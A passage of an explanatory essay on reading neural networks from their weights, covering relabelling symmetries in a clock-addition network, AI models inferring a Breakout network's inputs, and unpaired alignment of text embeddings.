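One can accept the relabelling argument and still expect to find the right labels in practice, because most relabellings of a complicated structure don't fit. For the clock network, we can count the ones that do. There are 12!, or about 479 million, ways to assign the twelve hours to its twelve symbols, if both inputs and the output share one assignment. Only four of them turn the network's table into correct addition. One is the intended assignment, and the other three multiply every hour by 5, 7 or 11, wrapping around the clock. Multiplying by 5, for example, turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 10 + 3 = 1, which is also correct on a clock. Once we know which symbol stands for one o'clock, only one of the four assignments is left.

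Larger networks may have less symmetry, in which case their structure alone could determine which meaning in a given list belongs to each symbol. The list would still have to come from outside the network. The counts above assume that the symbols are hours, and would be the same if they were months.

One success involves a network that Astra wrote for Breakout. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without telling them anything about the game. Both could analyse the weights with code but weren't allowed to run the network. They translated it into programs that reproduce its outputs in every board situation, and both inferred that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid. Claude also named the ball, its trail and the paddle. However, this network is unusually easy to read, because Astra designed it like a program and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Breakout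 is also one of the first games anyone would think of.

The best-known evidence from trained models concerns text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. Two models trained separately use different axes, and the usual way to align them is to run the same texts through both and match the resulting pairs of vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues instead trained a translator on unpaired vectors from the two models. The translated vectors had to resemble the second model's vectors, translating them back had to recover the originals, and the relations between vectors had to survive the translation. For many pairs of models, a text's translated vector was close to the one the second model gives that text.

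For example, if three texts have vectors that are 3, 4 and 5 units apart in both models, only one of the six ways to match them across the models preserves all the distances. If the three distances were equal, all six would. Real embeddings contain thousands of texts at irregular distances, so a far smaller share of the possible matches fits well.

The experiment weakens the relabelling argument for networks that deal with a familiar subject, but it relied on sample text as well as weights, because the vectors came from running text through both models. The method also needs the two collections of text to be reasonably similar. If one came from medical records and the other from sports reports, the translation that best matches the two clouds of vectors could pair unrelated texts.

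Matching a network to a second model also provides names for its inputs and outputs only if somebody already has those names for the second model. Similarly, a reader of weights who relies on memory needs to know a subject whose structure resembles the network's. For Ahmed's satellite classifier, Claude used CIFAR-10, where the class closest to a dark green patch of forest is "frog".
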